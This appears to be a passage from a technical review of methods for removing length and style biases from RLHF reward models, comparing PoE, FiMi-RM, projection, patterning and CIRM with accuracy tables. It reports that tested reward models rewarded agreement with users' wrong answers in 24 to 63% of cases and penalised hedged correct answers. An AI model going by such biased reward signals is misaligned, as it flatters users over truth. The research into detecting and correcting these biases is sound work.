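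PoE made the language model's responses shorter than an ordinary reward model did, and no worse. For a model based on Alpaca, an early open assistant, the average length on one dataset was 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 with the ordinary reward model and 586 with PoE. In direct comparisons with the ordinary reward model, PoE scored 57.5% with human judges and 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge, counting a tie as half a win. The human judges saw only a limited number of samples.

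PoE left much of the length shortcut in place. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. The bias-only expert seems to have learned more than length. Its accuracy was within a point of the main expert's at every model size the researchers tried and reached 66.7% at the largest, whereas always choosing the longer response would be right on at most about 63% of pairs in the open datasets mentioned above. The bias-only expert is therefore closer to the weak reference models trained on full inputs than to a length-only model, and the method risks suppressing some of what people value in a response.

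### Fitting the length bias directly

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a bias-only model that sees nothing except the number of tokens in a response. This small network, f, can represent a curved relation between length and reward, whereas many earlier corrections assumed a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

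1. Train the reward model r in the ordinary way, so that it acquires the length bias.
2. Train f to predict the rewards from length, by making the correlation |ρ(r, f)| as large as possible.
3. Train r to predict human preferences and avoid that correlation, with the loss L = L_BT + |ρ(r, f)|, where L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss.

In the last stage, training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time. As r changes, f learns any remaining relation to length, and r is then trained to remove it.

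Most bias-only models learn from the labels and capture a shortcut in the data, whereas the network f learns from the reward model's outputs and captures the bias that the reward model has actually acquired. This removes the risk, present in most dual-model methods, that the two models rely on different features, but the developer must know which feature to feed into f.

The fitted curve justified the extra flexibility. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The effect on accuracy is clearest when the test pairs are split by which response was longer (accuracy in percent):

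| Base model | Correction | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| | Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| | ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| | Length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| | ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| | FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

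The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per unit of length. ODIN trains separate outputs for length and quality. FiMi-RM came closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also used the Qwen reward models to label preference data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such data without reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. The length-adjusted win rate was 62.2% with FiMi-RM, 58.9% with ODIN and 58.6% without a correction. Responses averaged 174 tokens with FiMi-RM and 254 without a correction. These results suggest that removing the length bias did not remove the signal about quality. However, the method aims for zero correlation between reward and length, and the researchers question whether human preferences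 are that neutral.

### Biases that remain in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. For mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, and then with a much longer version of the correct one. An older model based on DeBERTa rewarded the extra length. Several newer models preferred the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had chosen training data that discouraged a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

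Fein and colleagues (2026) found other biases in all five models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The position of an answer in a list of options also affected its reward. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models could otherwise judge correctly, they gave agreement the higher reward in 24 to 63% of cases. Rewards also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

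Their correction needs no retraining. They average the reward model's internal vectors for long answers and for short ones, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. Before the model computes a reward from a vector h, they remove that direction:

h_new = h − (pᵀh) p

The correction reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and, in several models, position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm, probably because the two kinds of agreement share a direction inside the model.

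### Reweighting preference pairs and other rivals

The closest recent relative of the dual-model methods is patterning, which Wang and colleagues applied to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They train a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs and estimate how giving each pair more weight would change its losses on a benchmark. They then train a new reward model with the weights

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ

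The matrix χ holds the estimated effects, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, dμ lists the desired changes in the benchmark losses, and α sets the strength. A pair gains weight if it moves the losses in the desired direction. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs. Unlike JTT, which infers an instance's value from a mistake, patterning estimates the instance's effect on a stated goal, so it requires a benchmark on which the shortcut fails.

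*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses the RM-Bench benchmark to test three ways of correcting reward models without retraining. RM-Bench presents right and wrong answers in a short, a detailed and a formatted style. The right answer has the fuller style in the Easy part, the styles match in the Normal part, and the wrong answer has the fuller style in the Hard part. The paper's own method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity follows length, paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks or bold text, and sets them to their median values, changing less than 2% of the neurons. The other two methods are a length penalty and a regression that estimates how much of each reward is due to length. The table gives accuracies in percent.

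| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| | Patterning, 3 target losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| | Patterning, 15 target losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, 7B | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
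| | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM, 2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

A large gain on the Hard part can mean only that the reward model now favours short answers. With three target losses, patterning gained 14.2 points on the Hard part and lost 14.0 on the Easy part. The regression shifted FsfairX so far that it scored higher on the Hard part than on the Easy part. The average and the Normal part are better signs of real improvement. On both measures, the simple length penalty did as well on FsfairX as the best version of patterning did on Gemma. Both methods raised the average by 1.7 points, but patterning required a second training run and used losses on RM-Bench itself to set its weights.

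In the Easy part, patterning also cut accuracy by 44 points on harmless requests that a model should answer, a drop that its average does not show. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A practical advantage of instance weights is that they make it possible to find such pairs. The weights also transferred well to Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer could compute them once and use them for several models.

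CIRM avoids the trade-off mostly by making only small changes. When Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label preference data for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, CIRM raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. After adjustment for length, the penalty had the highest win rate at 44.0%, compared with 39.5% for CIRM and 37.8% without a correction. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether the evaluation favors longer answers.
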